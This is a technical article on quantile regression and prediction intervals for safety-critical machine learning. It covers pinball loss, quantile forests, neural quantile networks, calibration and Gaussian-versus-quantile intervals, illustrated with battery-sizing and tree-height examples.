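# Quantile regression for distribution-free prediction intervals in safety-critical machine learning

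## Why a single predicted number is not enough when errors are costly

A single predicted number gives no information about how large its errors are or how often they occur. For this reason, Pouplin, Jeffares and colleagues (2024), in *Relaxed Quantile Regression*, name medical decisions, autonomous driving and energy forecasting as fields that need prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain one future outcome with a stated probability. Quantile regression can produce these intervals. Ordinary regression predicts an average, while quantile regression predicts a level that an outcome will stay at or below with a chosen probability, such as 0.95. A low level and a high level together form an interval. Bassett and Koenker (1978) introduced the method for linear models in *Regression Quantiles*. Their estimators performed nearly as well as least squares, the standard way of fitting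 an average, when errors followed the Gaussian bell curve, and substantially better for a wide class of other error shapes. Economists adopted the method, and Koenker and Hallock (2001), in *Quantile Regression*, illustrated it with chief executives' pay, food spending and newborn babies' weight. Machine-learning researchers now fit quantiles with neural networks.

Suppose a buyer must choose q, the number of hours a backup battery can run a piece of equipment during a power cut. The length of a cut, T, follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 hour, so the chance that a cut lasts longer than q hours is e^(−q). Each surplus hour of capacity costs 1 unit of money, and each missing hour costs 19.

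Consider adding a little capacity to a battery of q hours. If the cut ends within q hours, the addition goes to waste, at a price of c_over per hour. If the cut lasts longer, the addition saves c_under per hour. More capacity therefore pays for itself as long as c_under × P(T > q) is larger than c_over × P(T ≤ q), and the expected cost is lowest where the two sides are equal:

P(T ≤ q) = c_under / (c_under + c_over) = 19 / 20 = 0.95

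The best battery lasts as long as the 0.95-quantile of the power cuts' lengths, the length that 95 percent of cuts do not exceed. For this distribution, that is ln 20, or about 3.00 hours. A battery that lasts q hours has an expected shortage of e^(−q) hours and an expected surplus of q − 1 + e^(−q) hours, so the expected cost per power cut is 20e^(−q) + q − 1.

| Battery lasts | Point in the distribution | Chance of running out | Cost of missing hours | Cost of surplus hours | Total |
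|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 h | median | 50% | 9.50 | 0.19 | 9.69 |
| 1.00 h | mean | 37% | 6.99 | 0.37 | 7.36 |
| 3.00 h | 0.95-quantile | 5% | 0.95 | 2.05 | 3.00 |
| 4.61 h | 0.99-quantile | 1% | 0.19 | 3.62 | 3.81 |
| 9.21 h | 0.9999-quantile | 0.01% | 0.00 | 8.21 | 8.21 |

A battery sized for the mean costs about 7.36, nearly all of it from hours without power, while one sized for the 0.95-quantile costs about 3.00. A battery sized for the 0.9999-quantile almost never runs out, but it costs more than the one sized for the mean.

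Operations researchers call this calculation the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must stock newspapers before knowing the day's demand. *Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand* (van der Haar, Willems and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for an order that depends on inputs such as the season or the location. *Variable Selection for Feature-Based Newsvendor* (Yuan and Wang, 2026) shows that the newsvendor's average cost is a fixed multiple of the pinball loss, the asymmetric absolute error that a quantile model minimises. For the battery the multiple is 20, so fitting the 0.95-quantile also minimises the buyer's cost.

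The best single-number prediction depends on how errors are penalized. The mean is best under squared error, the median under absolute error, and a quantile under a linear penalty that weighs overprediction and underprediction differently, a result that Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, traces back to Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961. Gneiting also simulated a mismatch between the prediction and the penalty. One forecaster knew the process behind a volatile asset price and always predicted its true mean. Another predicted 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 days, the constant forecast had the lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the informed forecaster had predicted the mean when absolute error favors the median. Using the same knowledge to predict the median reduced the informed forecaster's error to 0.86.

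The 0.95 rule depends on costs that rise in proportion to the error, which is often a rough approximation where safety is concerned. A vaccine refrigerator may survive ten minutes without power but lose its entire contents after two hours. Gneiting showed that a quantile is still the best choice if costs are proportional on some transformed scale of hours, such as a logarithmic one. He also showed that if costs grow with the square of the error, at different rates for shortage and surplus, the best choice is an expectile, not a quantile. A designer who faces such costs has to work them out before choosing a level.

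### Predictions that depend on the inputs

The battery buyer usually knows the site, the season, and the age of the power line in advance. These are the inputs, x. The conditional distribution of the outcome describes how likely each value is, given x. The conditional mean is its average. The conditional quantile at level τ is the value that the outcome stays at or below with probability τ, given x. A prediction interval usually runs from one conditional quantile to another. For example, the interval from the 0.05-quantile to the 0.95-quantile contains 90 percent of the outcomes.

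The conditional mean can be a value that never occurs. *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Henning, 2026) gives the example of a car in the middle lane where a road splits. About half of human drivers steer left and half steer right, so a model that predicts the average steers straight at the divider. An interval from the 0.05-quantile to the 0.95-quantile would be wide, and its width would indicate that the average is unreliable. But the interval would still include the path into the divider, because quantile intervals describe the spread of the outcomes and don't show gaps within it.

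Spread often varies with the inputs, which statisticians call heteroscedasticity. Suppose that power cuts last 0.5 hours on average in a town and 1.5 hours at a rural site, both with exponential distributions. The lengths at the rural site are spread three times as widely, and the 0.95-quantile is 4.49 hours there against 1.50 hours in the town. Engineers commonly add a fixed safety margin to an average prediction. Yuan and Wang work through a linear model in which the spread is the same for every input, and the best decision in that model is the predicted trend plus one constant. Under heteroscedasticity, a constant margin is too small at some inputs and larger than necessary at others.

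A prediction interval is easy to confuse with a confidence interval for a mean, which is usually far narrower. Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, a lesson on simple linear regression, explains that a confidence interval estimates the average response at a given x, while a prediction interval estimates where the next response is likely to fall. With records of 10,000 power cuts, the buyer in the first example would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.98 to 1.02 hours. That interval would be correct for the mean, but fewer than 2 percent of future power cuts would fall inside it. More data would shrink the confidence interval towards a point without reducing the variation in the lengths of the power cuts.

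Even that shrinking depends on assumptions. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) consider inputs that vary continuously, so that no value repeats. They prove that any confidence interval for the conditional mean that is valid for every possible data distribution must also contain the next outcome with the same probability, which makes it a prediction interval as well. This is because a finite sample isn't enough to distinguish a smooth average with noisy outcomes from a jagged average with almost no noise. Someone who wants valid statements without assumptions is therefore better off predicting outcomes than averages.

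### Coverage and the meaning of "distribution-free"

Coverage is the probability that the outcome falls inside the interval, or the share of cases in which it did. The nominal level, 1 − α, is the interval's stated coverage, and the miscoverage rate, α, is the share of outcomes allowed outside the interval. A 90 percent interval has α = 0.1.

Marginal coverage averages over all cases, while conditional coverage averages only over cases with the same inputs. The two sites show how much these can differ. A planner who ignores the site and wants batteries to run out in 5 percent of all power cuts would buy 3.47 hours of capacity for each site. Marginal coverage is then 95 percent, but conditional coverage is 99.9 percent in the town and 90.1 percent at the rural site, where the equipment loses power about twice as often as the 5 percent target. The uniform battery also has a higher expected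 cost, at 3.96 per power cut against 3.00 for a battery matched to each site.

Any guarantee about future coverage needs an assumption about how new cases relate to past ones. The usual assumption is exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the data does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card dealt changes the odds for the next. The durations of power cuts on a deteriorating grid are not exchangeable, because later cuts tend to be longer.

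With these terms "distribution-free" has an exact meaning. A method turns n past cases into a rule C that assigns an interval to every input. Its marginal coverage is distribution-free if

P(the outcome of the new case lies in C(x) for its input x) ≥ 1 − α

whatever the distribution of the data. The guarantees that Angelopoulos and colleagues set out hold for any finite n and for any underlying model, including one that fits badly. They still assume that the past cases and the new case are exchangeable. The probability in the formula is an average over new cases and over the past data that happened to be available, so it permits the imbalance between the town and the rural site. It also puts no limit on how wide the intervals are.

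Pouplin and colleagues describe quantile regression as "assumption-free", which is fair in the sense that it does not require specifying the shape of the error distribution. However, intervals taken directly from estimated quantiles have no finite-sample coverage guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that such intervals have guaranteed coverage only if the data distribution meets regularity conditions. Conformal prediction, which adjusts intervals using ranked errors on held-out data, does not require those conditions.

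### One-sided bounds and the cost of width

In many safety decisions, only one direction of error is dangerous, as when a power cut lasts longer than expected. The designer of a braking system needs to know the longest plausible stopping distance, and a maintenance planner needs to know the shortest plausible remaining life of a part. Each needs a one-sided bound, which is a single conditional quantile. The designer needs a high quantile of stopping distance, and the planner needs a low quantile of remaining life.

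*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) applies the same logic to weather forecasts. It considers a user who pays C for each unit of protection and loses L for each unit of bad weather left unprotected. The level of protection with the lowest expected cost is the quantile at level 1 − C/L. For the battery, C = 1 and L = 20, since a missing hour does 20 units of damage but saves the 1 unit that the capacity would have cost. The rule also covers yes-or-no decisions, in which the user acts whenever the predicted quantile reaches a critical threshold. If protection against rain costs a tenth of the damage it prevents, the user should take it whenever the 0.9-quantile of rainfall is above zero. The rule assumes that the forecast quantiles are reliable.

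When a decision depends only on the upper end of a two-sided interval, that end has a higher level than the interval itself. For the exponential distribution with a mean of 1 hour, the interval from the 0.05- to the 0.95-quantile runs from 0.05 to 3.00 hours. This is a 90 percent interval, but its upper end is a 95 percent bound. A buyer who asked for a 95 percent interval and sized the battery by its upper end would get the 0.975-quantile, 3.69 hours, and pay 3.19 per power cut instead of the 3.00 they would pay at the 0.95-quantile.

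Any two quantile levels that differ by 0.9 give a 90 percent interval. Pouplin and colleagues point out that the usual choice, which leaves out equal probability on each side, is wider than necessary when the distribution is skewed. But a narrower interval is useful only if its ends are at the levels the decision requires. For the battery, the narrowest 90 percent interval runs from 0 to 2.30 hours, about a fifth narrower than the equal-tailed one. It would be a poor guide for this purchase, because a battery that lasts 2.30 hours runs out in 10 percent of power cuts, twice as many as a battery sized to the upper end of the equal-tailed interval.

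Coverage alone is just as poor a criterion. The interval from zero to infinity contains the length of every power cut but doesn't help a buyer choose a battery size. A model could reach exactly 90 percent coverage by issuing infinite intervals for nine cases in ten, chosen at random, and an empty interval for the tenth. Evaluators therefore usually fix the coverage and then compare widths, most often the mean width over a test set. With a method that guarantees coverage, a badly fitting model produces wide intervals, possibly infinite ones. These wide intervals reflect the model's uncertainty, and can be a signal to pass a case to a person or to collect more data before deciding.

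Data for a high quantile can also be missing because of the decision itself. van der Haar and colleagues study shops that record sales rather than demand, so demand beyond the available stock goes unrecorded. They note that this is most likely to affect the upper quantiles. The battery example has the same problem if the only record of power cuts is a log that stops when the battery runs out. With a 1-hour battery, every longer cut would be logged as 1 hour. The 0.95-quantile of the logged lengths would then be exactly 1 hour, and fitting a model to them without correction would lead to choosing the 1-hour battery, which runs out in 37 percent of power cuts.

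## How a model learns conditional quantiles

Training data never contain a conditional quantile. They hold one outcome per case, such as the length of one power cut at one site, and a model has to work out from many such cases which level 95 percent of outcomes would stay under. Quantile regression does this by minimising the pinball loss. For an outcome y, a prediction q and a level τ, the loss is

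ρ_τ(y, q) = τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

At τ = 0.95, an outcome one hour above the prediction gives a loss of 0.95 and an outcome one hour below it gives a loss of 0.05, the same 19-to-1 ratio as in the battery example. At τ = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error in either direction.

To see why this loss leads to a quantile, suppose that the outcome Y has a continuous distribution and write F(q) for P(Y ≤ q). Raising q slightly reduces the loss at rate τ for every outcome above q and increases it at rate 1 − τ for every outcome below. The expected loss therefore changes at the rate

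d/dq E[ρ_τ(Y, q)] = −τ(1 − F(q)) + (1 − τ)F(q) = F(q) − τ

This is negative when F(q) is below τ and positive when F(q) is above it, so the minimum is at the τ-quantile, where F(q) = τ. The same argument holds at every input x, so a model with unlimited data that could choose its prediction freely at each input would learn the conditional quantile. Nava and Sigrist (2026), in *Laplace Approximations for Mixed-Effects and Gaussian Process Quantile Regression*, cite a 2016 result that the pinball loss is the only loss with this property, apart from versions of it on a transformed scale.

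A small example shows the loss at work on data. Take the outcomes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, and let τ = 0.75.

| Prediction | Loss from outcomes below | Loss from outcomes above | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 13.50 | 14.25 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 12.00 | 13.50 |
| 6 (the mean) | 3.50 | 10.50 | 14.00 |

The loss is smallest when the prediction is 4. If the largest outcome changes from 20 to 200, the mean rises from 6 to 42, but the best prediction is still 4. The best prediction depends on how many outcomes lie on each side of it, and moving an outcome further away on the same side does not change that count.

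High quantiles lack this stability. For any τ above 0.8, the best prediction for these five numbers is the largest of them, so it rises from 20 to 200 when that number does. A high quantile fitted to few cases can depend on one or two extreme outcomes.

### The main estimators

Linear quantile regression predicts q(x) = b₀ + b₁x, with more terms if there are more inputs. The pinball loss has a kink where the error is zero, so the coefficients have no simple formula like the one for least squares. The standard solution splits each error into two non-negative parts: u, the distance of the outcome above the line, and v, its distance below. Fitting the line then means solving

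minimise Σ [τuᵢ + (1 − τ)vᵢ] subject to yᵢ = b₀ + b₁xᵢ + uᵢ − vᵢ and uᵢ, vᵢ ≥ 0

Every term is linear, so this is a linear programme, and standard solvers find its global minimum. Each quantile level has its own line, and the slopes can differ. Nava and Sigrist fitted such models to the mathematics scores of pupils in 160 American high schools, with a separate intercept and slope for each school. Higher socioeconomic status was associated with higher median scores, but the association was weaker at the 0.05-quantile. A regression on the mean would not have shown this difference, because it would have given only a single slope.

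A straight line is often too rigid. Quantile regression forests, which Nicolai Meinshausen introduced in 2006, estimate quantiles by weighting the training outcomes instead of minimising the pinball loss. The algorithm grows an ordinary random forest, a collection of decision trees each trained on a random part of the data. For a new case, the algorithm finds the leaf in each tree that contains the case. It splits each tree's weight equally among the training outcomes in that leaf, then averages each outcome's weight over the trees. The predicted τ-quantile is the smallest outcome at which the running total of the weights reaches τ.

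Suppose a forest has two trees. A new case lands in a leaf with outcomes 2 and 4 in one tree and a leaf with outcomes 2, 3, 4 and 20 in the other. The averaged weights are 3/8 for 2, 1/8 for 3, 3/8 for 4 and 1/8 for 20. The running total of the weights is 0.5 at 3 and 0.875 at 4, so the 0.75-quantile is 4 and the 0.9-quantile is 20. All quantiles come from the same weighted list, so a higher level can never have a lower prediction. The forest can't predict anything above the largest outcome in its training data.

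Random forests need tuning to estimate quantiles. *Targeted tuning of random forests for quantile estimation and prediction intervals* (2025) used a simulation with 1,080 datasets to compare forests with default settings, forests tuned for quantiles, and intervals built from a forest's ordinary prediction errors. Coverage varied more from dataset to dataset with the default settings. Tuning removed the advantage that earlier work had reported for the error-based intervals. *PRecover 1.0* (2026), which fits quantile forests, boosted trees and neural networks side by side, reuses the settings chosen for ordinary predictions instead of tuning for quantiles.

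Gradient boosting builds a prediction from many small trees in sequence. For τ = 0.9, it starts from a constant and labels each training case +0.9 if the outcome lies above the current prediction and −0.1 if it lies below. The labels give the direction in which to change each prediction to reduce the pinball loss. The algorithm fits a small tree to the labels, which tends to separate predictions that are too low from those that are too high. The labels don't show the size of an error, so common implementations then set each leaf's value to the 0.9-quantile of its errors. The algorithm adds a fraction of that value to the prediction and repeats the process, often hundreds of times. Each quantile level normally needs its own sequence of trees.

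A neural network can predict several quantile levels at once, with one output per level, if it is trained to minimise the sum of their pinball losses. Brettin and Zanna (2026), in *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks*, used 19 outputs, from the 0.05- to the 0.95-quantile. The sum can be weighted towards the levels that matter most. *Beyond MSE* (2026) describes a rainfall network with outputs at 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95, with a weight of 1 for the median and 0.5 for each upper level.

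Another design gives the network the quantile level as an input. Each training step draws a new random level and applies the pinball loss for that level. After training, the user can ask for any quantile. *QUTCC* (2025) uses this design for image reconstruction. This flexibility makes the learning problem harder. In a benchmark by Pouplin and colleagues, networks of this kind came within 2.5 percentage points of 90 percent coverage on 9 of 12 datasets, while networks with two fixed outputs did so on all 12.

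### When predicted quantiles cross

When models are fitted separately at different levels, the fitted value for a lower quantile can exceed that for a higher one, which is called quantile crossing. For example, if the fitted 0.05-quantile is 1 + 2x and the fitted 0.95-quantile is 4 + x, the lines meet at x = 3, and at x = 5 the lower end of the interval is 11 while the upper end is 9. Taken literally, crossing implies negative probabilities. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) treats it as a failure of validity and "not merely a numerical inconvenience".

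The simplest remedy, which Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon proposed in 2010, is to sort the predictions. At x = 5 the interval then runs from 9 to 11. Sorting can improve accuracy, according to *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025), but it discards the relation the model had learned between the levels. It also doesn't change the underlying fit, so the interval still has zero width at x = 3, where the two lines meet.

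A network can instead rule out crossing by design. It predicts the lowest quantile directly and then adds a positive step for each higher level:

q₁ = h₁, and qⱼ = qⱼ₋₁ + ln(1 + exp(hⱼ)) for j = 2, 3, …

Here the h values are the network's raw outputs, and the logarithm is positive for any value of h. *Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction* (2026) applies positive steps to the logarithm of survival time, which also keeps every predicted time above zero.

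Joint training with a penalty discourages crossing but does not rule it out. The network predicts all levels directly, and the training loss includes a penalty whenever a quantile exceeds the next higher one. Brettin and Zanna compared this with the positive-step design on three simulated datasets, each with 10,000 training cases, and trained 100 networks per method from different random starting weights. On a dataset whose spread depended on the input, the penalty reduced the share of test cases with any crossing from more than 25 percent to less than 3 percent. The penalised networks were also slightly more accurate than networks without the penalty. The positive-step networks produced no crossings, but their quantiles were less accurate on all three datasets, probably because errors in the steps add up and make training unstable.

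Those crossing rates include any crossing among 19 closely spaced levels. A model that predicts only the 0.05- and 0.95-quantiles has far fewer chances to cross. If it does cross, it may be more useful to distrust the model at those inputs, since the ends of a 90 percent interval should be far apart wherever outcomes vary.

### Calibration and sharpness

Predicted quantiles can be in the right order but at the wrong levels. A quantile model is calibrated on average if, for every τ, a fraction τ of outcomes falls at or below the predicted τ-quantile. It is sharp if its intervals are narrow. The pinball loss rewards both, but Chung, Neiswanger and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Pinball Loss* that it balances them in a way that the user can't control and that depends on how flexible the model is.

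Chung and colleagues prove that for any finite dataset, and any model that is perfectly calibrated on it, there is another model with a lower pinball loss at every level and worse calibration. An extreme case is a network that passes through every training outcome. Its pinball loss on those data is zero at all levels, but its quantiles coincide and its intervals have no width. The derivation above still holds because it concerns the expected loss over the whole distribution, not the loss on a limited sample, which a flexible model can fit too closely. In a simulation by Chung and colleagues, the pinball loss on test data continued to fall during training while calibration on the same data got worse, and the selected model's intervals were too narrow for the true noise, so they covered too few outcomes.

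Their main alternative for neural networks separates the two aims:

loss = (1 − λ) × calibration term + λ × width term

The calibration term depends on the share of outcomes below the predicted quantile. If the share is too small, the term is the average distance by which outcomes exceed the prediction, so reducing it raises the quantile. If the share is too large, the term is the average distance by which outcomes fall below the prediction, so reducing it lowers the quantile. The width term applies only when an interval covers more outcomes than it should. The user sets λ, for instance by testing which value gives the best calibration within subgroups.

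Another proposal is to train on the interval score, which is the width of the interval plus 2/α times the distance from the interval to any outcome outside it. As Pouplin and colleagues note, this score is proportional to the summed pinball losses of the two ends, so for a single interval the two objectives have the same minimum. They differ when a network learns all levels together, because the factor 2/α gives more weight to the outermost intervals.

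Chung and colleagues also propose a method that works with any regression model. It fits an ordinary regression model, collects the errors of training cases with similar inputs, computes the quantiles of those errors, and trains a second model to predict those quantiles. This was the best calibrated method on 7 of 8 small benchmark datasets. It depends on having enough similar cases, which become scarce as the number of input variables grows.

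The harder test used recordings from DIII-D, an experimental nuclear fusion reactor that General Atomics operates. Live experiments are expensive, so researchers use such recordings to build models of the plasma, then use the models to develop controllers. The networks predicted 10 signals describing the state of the plasma, each from 468 inputs, which were too many for the method based on similar cases. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between a quantile's level and the observed share of outcomes below that quantile. Both columns average over the 10 signals.

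| Training objective | Calibration error (percentage points) | Interval width (pinball loss = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Pinball loss | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Combined calibration and width loss | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Interval score | 3.9 | 2.1 |

The pinball network had the narrowest intervals for every signal. The combined loss gave better calibration on eight signals, tied on one, and did worse on one. Its intervals were about a third wider, which is a moderate drawback if the pinball network's were too narrow.

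Some of the improvement in this work comes from how Chung and colleagues formed training batches rather than from the loss. They grouped cases with similar inputs so that the network has to be calibrated within each group. On a benchmark dataset about the energy use of buildings, this reduced the calibration error of pinball training from 10.2 to 6.9 points. The combined loss with random batches had an error of 9.2. Someone who already trains with the pinball loss could therefore try grouped batches before replacing the loss.

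Later work further weakened the case for a new objective. *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (Dheur and Ben Taieb, 2023) added the calibration term of Chung and colleagues to pinball training and tested it on 57 datasets. The term reduced calibration error, but ordinary pinball training followed by a correction on held-out data, known as conformalized quantile regression, was significantly better in both calibration and overall accuracy. That correction requires a calibration set, which took up 15 percent of the data in the study, so a calibration term in the training loss remains an option where labelled data are too scarce to set any aside. *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression* (2024) makes the correction part of each training step, which calibrates about as well as correcting afterwards and fits the data better.

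### Intervals without fixed quantile levels

Except for the few that learn every level, these methods require the user to choose the quantile levels of the interval's two ends in advance. With Relaxed Quantile Regression, developed by Pouplin and colleagues, the user chooses only the coverage. The network has two outputs, a and b, and the loss depends on the product κ = (y − a)(y − b), which is negative when the outcome y lies between them and positive when it lies outside. For an interval with nominal coverage 1 − α, the loss is (1 − α)κ when y is outside and α|κ| when it is inside.

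At the minimum, the derivatives of the expected loss with respect to a and b are both zero. Subtracting one from the other leaves

(1 − α) × P(outside) = α × P(inside)

which holds only if P(inside) = 1 − α. The coverage is therefore correct without any reference to particular quantiles. Exchanging a and b does not change the loss, so the smaller output can always serve as the lower end and crossing is not an issue.

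Minimizing the loss gives correct coverage, but it also places the interval so that the outcomes inside and outside it have the same mean. With a skewed distribution, this can make the interval wider than necessary. For example, if the lengths of power cuts follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 hour, the 90 percent interval would run from 0.08 to 3.93 hours, while the equal-tailed interval runs from 0.05 to 3.00 hours. Pouplin and colleagues therefore add a width penalty of λ(b − a)²/2. The penalty lowers coverage by 2λ, so they train for a level 2λ higher to compensate.

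Their simulation with skewed noise shows the same pattern. For 80 percent intervals, the mean width was 1.61 with ordinary quantile regression, 1.72 with the relaxed loss without the penalty, and 1.50 with the relaxed loss and the penalty, all with coverage of 80 or 81 percent. The advantage was smaller on 12 real datasets. At a nominal level of 90 percent, the relaxed method missed the target coverage by an average of 0.93 percentage points, compared with 1.45 for quantile regression. It had the narrowest or joint narrowest intervals on 9 datasets, compared with 8 for quantile regression. However, the user no longer knows the quantile level of either end of the interval, which rules the method out for decisions that depend on a one-sided bound, such as choosing a battery.

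The method has also worked less well outside the setting it was built for. In *Quantile-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks*, Park, Song and Lim (2026) applied it to networks that predict a value for each node of a graph, such as a county or a road junction, from the node's neighbours. With a target of 90 percent, its coverage ranged from 72 to 93 percent over 19 datasets and reached the target on six. The intervals also varied too little between nodes, because averaging over neighbours blurs the differences between them. Their own method predicts a centre and a half-width, and its loss directly penalises the gap between observed and intended coverage. With a tuned width penalty, it reached 90 percent on all 19 datasets. But its intervals are symmetric around the centre, so they cannot adapt to skew. They were also probably wider than necessary on eight datasets, where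 they covered 98 percent or more.

### Readable formulas

Boosted trees and neural networks are hard for a person to check, which is a drawback when regulators or operators must approve a model. Oude Hoekstra and den Hengst (2025), in *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles*, search for a short formula instead. Their program starts with random formulas, then repeatedly combines, alters and simplifies them, favouring those with a low pinball loss. Each symbol has a complexity score, from 1 for an addition to 4 for a logarithm. The program keeps the best formula at each total complexity, and the final choice is the formula after which more complexity brings little improvement.

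Across 122 datasets, the formulas had an average normalised pinball loss of 0.015 at the 0.9-quantile, against 0.020 for single decision trees and 0.025 for LightGBM, a widely used boosting program. Their average complexity was about 10, compared with 211 for the trees. The share of outcomes below the predicted quantile differed from 0.9 by an average of 4.9 percentage points for the formulas and 3.9 for LightGBM. The formulas thus had a lower pinball loss than LightGBM but slightly worse calibration, as Chung and colleagues had warned could happen. The search took nearly 200 times as long as LightGBM, and on large datasets with few inputs the formulas were often less accurate than tree-based models.

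Each formula gives one quantile. *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in symbolic regression, points out that two formulas fitted at α/2 and 1 − α/2 would form a prediction interval. Oude Hoekstra and den Hengst leave calibrated intervals to future work.

Their case study concerns the fuel that an airline's Boeing 777s burned on flights between 2019 and 2023. The airline needs a high quantile in order to load enough fuel, and industry rules require a model that people can inspect. The inputs are the distance D in kilometres, the number of passengers P, the average wind W along the route, and a "speeding factor" S. This factor is normally 1. It rises when a flight leaves late and takes less time than planned, or leaves early and takes longer. The search produced these formulas for fuel in kilograms:

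median = 7.216D + 0.003D(P + 0.045D − 7.22W) + 1676.6

0.9-quantile = 2360.4S² + D(P + 2126.03) / (238.2S + 0.45W)

Actual consumption stayed at or below the first formula on 51 percent of flights and at or below the second on 91 percent, close to the intended levels for both. Speeding appears only in the second formula. Oude Hoekstra and den Hengst conclude that speeding causes extreme fuel use, and that airlines could save fuel by departing on time.

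The formula does not support that conclusion, because S also appears in the denominator, where a higher value reduces the prediction. For a flight of 6,000 kilometres with 300 passengers and no wind, the predicted 0.9-quantile is about 63,500 kg at S = 1 and about 58,400 kg at S = 1.1. The squared term outweighs this effect only on flights of less than about 500 kilometres. A higher S may reduce the prediction because S measures flight times rather than speed, so it may also reflect shorter routes and other causes of a quick flight. A reader can find this problem with a pocket calculator, but could not do so with an ensemble of hundreds of trees. An airline would have to resolve it before using the formula to decide how much fuel a delayed flight should carry.

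## Intervals with and without the Gaussian assumption

Quantile regression fits each end of an interval to the data, whereas a Gaussian model derives both ends, and every other quantile, from a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If outcomes are Gaussian, their τ-quantile is μ + zσ, where z depends only on τ. A 90 percent interval therefore runs from μ − 1.645σ to μ + 1.645σ, and the multiple 1.645 is the same for every input and dataset.

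A neural network for this purpose has two outputs, μ(x) and σ(x), so its intervals can widen where outcomes vary more. Nix and Weigend proposed such networks in 1994. Training usually maximises the likelihood, which is the probability density that the model gives to the observed outcomes. This amounts to minimising the sum over the training cases of

ln σ(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ(x)²)

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) presents this loss as an alternative to squared error, which trains only the mean. The first term stops σ from growing without limit, and the second penalises errors that are large relative to σ. For a given μ, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error. A flexible model with enough data therefore learns the true mean and standard deviation even when the outcomes are not Gaussian. In that case, the intervals are wrong because the multiples of σ used to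 build them assume a Gaussian distribution.

Training also has problems when data is limited. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) points out that where the predicted mean is poor, a network can reduce its loss by raising σ instead of improving the mean. A network that fits every training outcome exactly can reduce its loss without limit by shrinking σ toward zero, because the loss includes ln σ. Nix and Weigend recommended holding σ fixed at first while the network learns the mean. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) fits the variance only after training the mean, using the finished network's internal representations. On all but one of its datasets, this gave likelihoods at least as good as those from joint training.

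Brettin and Zanna tried 144 combinations of training settings on each of three simulated datasets and found that pinball training was somewhat more robust to the choice of settings than Gaussian training. The margin was small on one dataset, where 69 percent of the quantile networks came within 5 percent of their best loss, compared with 66 percent of the Gaussian ones.

### A Gaussian interval for a skewed outcome

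If the lengths of power cuts follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 hour, their standard deviation is also 1 hour. The 90 percent Gaussian interval then runs from −0.645 to 2.645 hours, while the true 0.05- and 0.95-quantiles are 0.05 and 3.00 hours. About a fifth of the Gaussian interval consists of negative lengths, which are impossible. No power cut can fall below the interval, but 7.1 percent last longer than its upper limit.

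A buyer who sized a battery by the interval's upper end would run out of power in 7.1 percent of power cuts instead of 5 percent, even though the interval's overall coverage of 92.9 percent looks slightly cautious. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) addresses this imbalance by limiting the misses on each side separately, which makes the intervals slightly less efficient.

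The error grows quickly at higher levels:

| Level of upper bound | Gaussian bound | True quantile | Power cuts longer than the Gaussian bound | Multiple of the stated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.28 h | 2.30 h | 10.2% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 2.64 h | 3.00 h | 7.1% | 1.4 |
| 0.99 | 3.33 h | 4.61 h | 3.6% | 3.6 |
| 0.999 | 4.09 h | 6.91 h | 1.7% | 17 |
| 0.9999 | 4.72 h | 9.21 h | 0.9% | 89 |

At the 0.9 level the Gaussian bound is almost exactly right, but only because the two distributions happen to have nearly the same 0.9 quantile. A test at that level would not reveal that the 99.9 percent bound fails 17 times as often as stated. More data would not correct this error, since the table already uses the exact mean and standard deviation.

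Some outcomes are close to Gaussian, and one reason is the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent effects tends towards a Gaussian distribution. Brettin and Zanna fitted Gaussian and quantile networks to weather records. The Gaussian networks described daily maximum temperatures at 1,501 stations fairly well, but the quantile networks did much better on rainfall, which is skewed and never negative.

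Schrödter, Pauls and Gieseke (2026), in *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression*, compared intervals with and without the Gaussian assumption for tree heights predicted from satellite data. They kept most of an existing network fixed, retrained its output layers, and tested it on about 49,000 laser measurements taken from the International Space Station. Their third model, log-Gaussian, fits a Gaussian to the logarithm of height, which rules out negative heights.

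| Model | Mean width, 50% interval | Coverage | Mean width, 90% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3.93 m | 70% | 9.59 m | 94% |
| Log-Gaussian | 3.67 m | 63% | 9.61 m | 94% |
| Quantile | 2.69 m | 49% | 7.10 m | 90% |

The Gaussian intervals were too wide, especially in the middle of the distribution. This happens when most errors are small and a few are very large, because the large ones inflate σ. Ruling out negative heights improved the 50 percent interval but not the 90 percent one. The quantile network's 90 percent intervals were lopsided, typically reaching about 2.5 metres above the predicted median and 0.8 metres below it. A training adjustment for misplaced laser measurements made the quantile network perform worse, narrowing its 90 percent intervals to 6.34 metres and reducing their coverage to 87 percent.

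A designer can also choose a more flexible distribution than the Gaussian, with extra parameters for skew and tail weight. This weakens the assumption about shape but does not remove it. Brettin and Zanna note that one popular choice still gives negative rainfall some probability.

### What the Gaussian assumption saves

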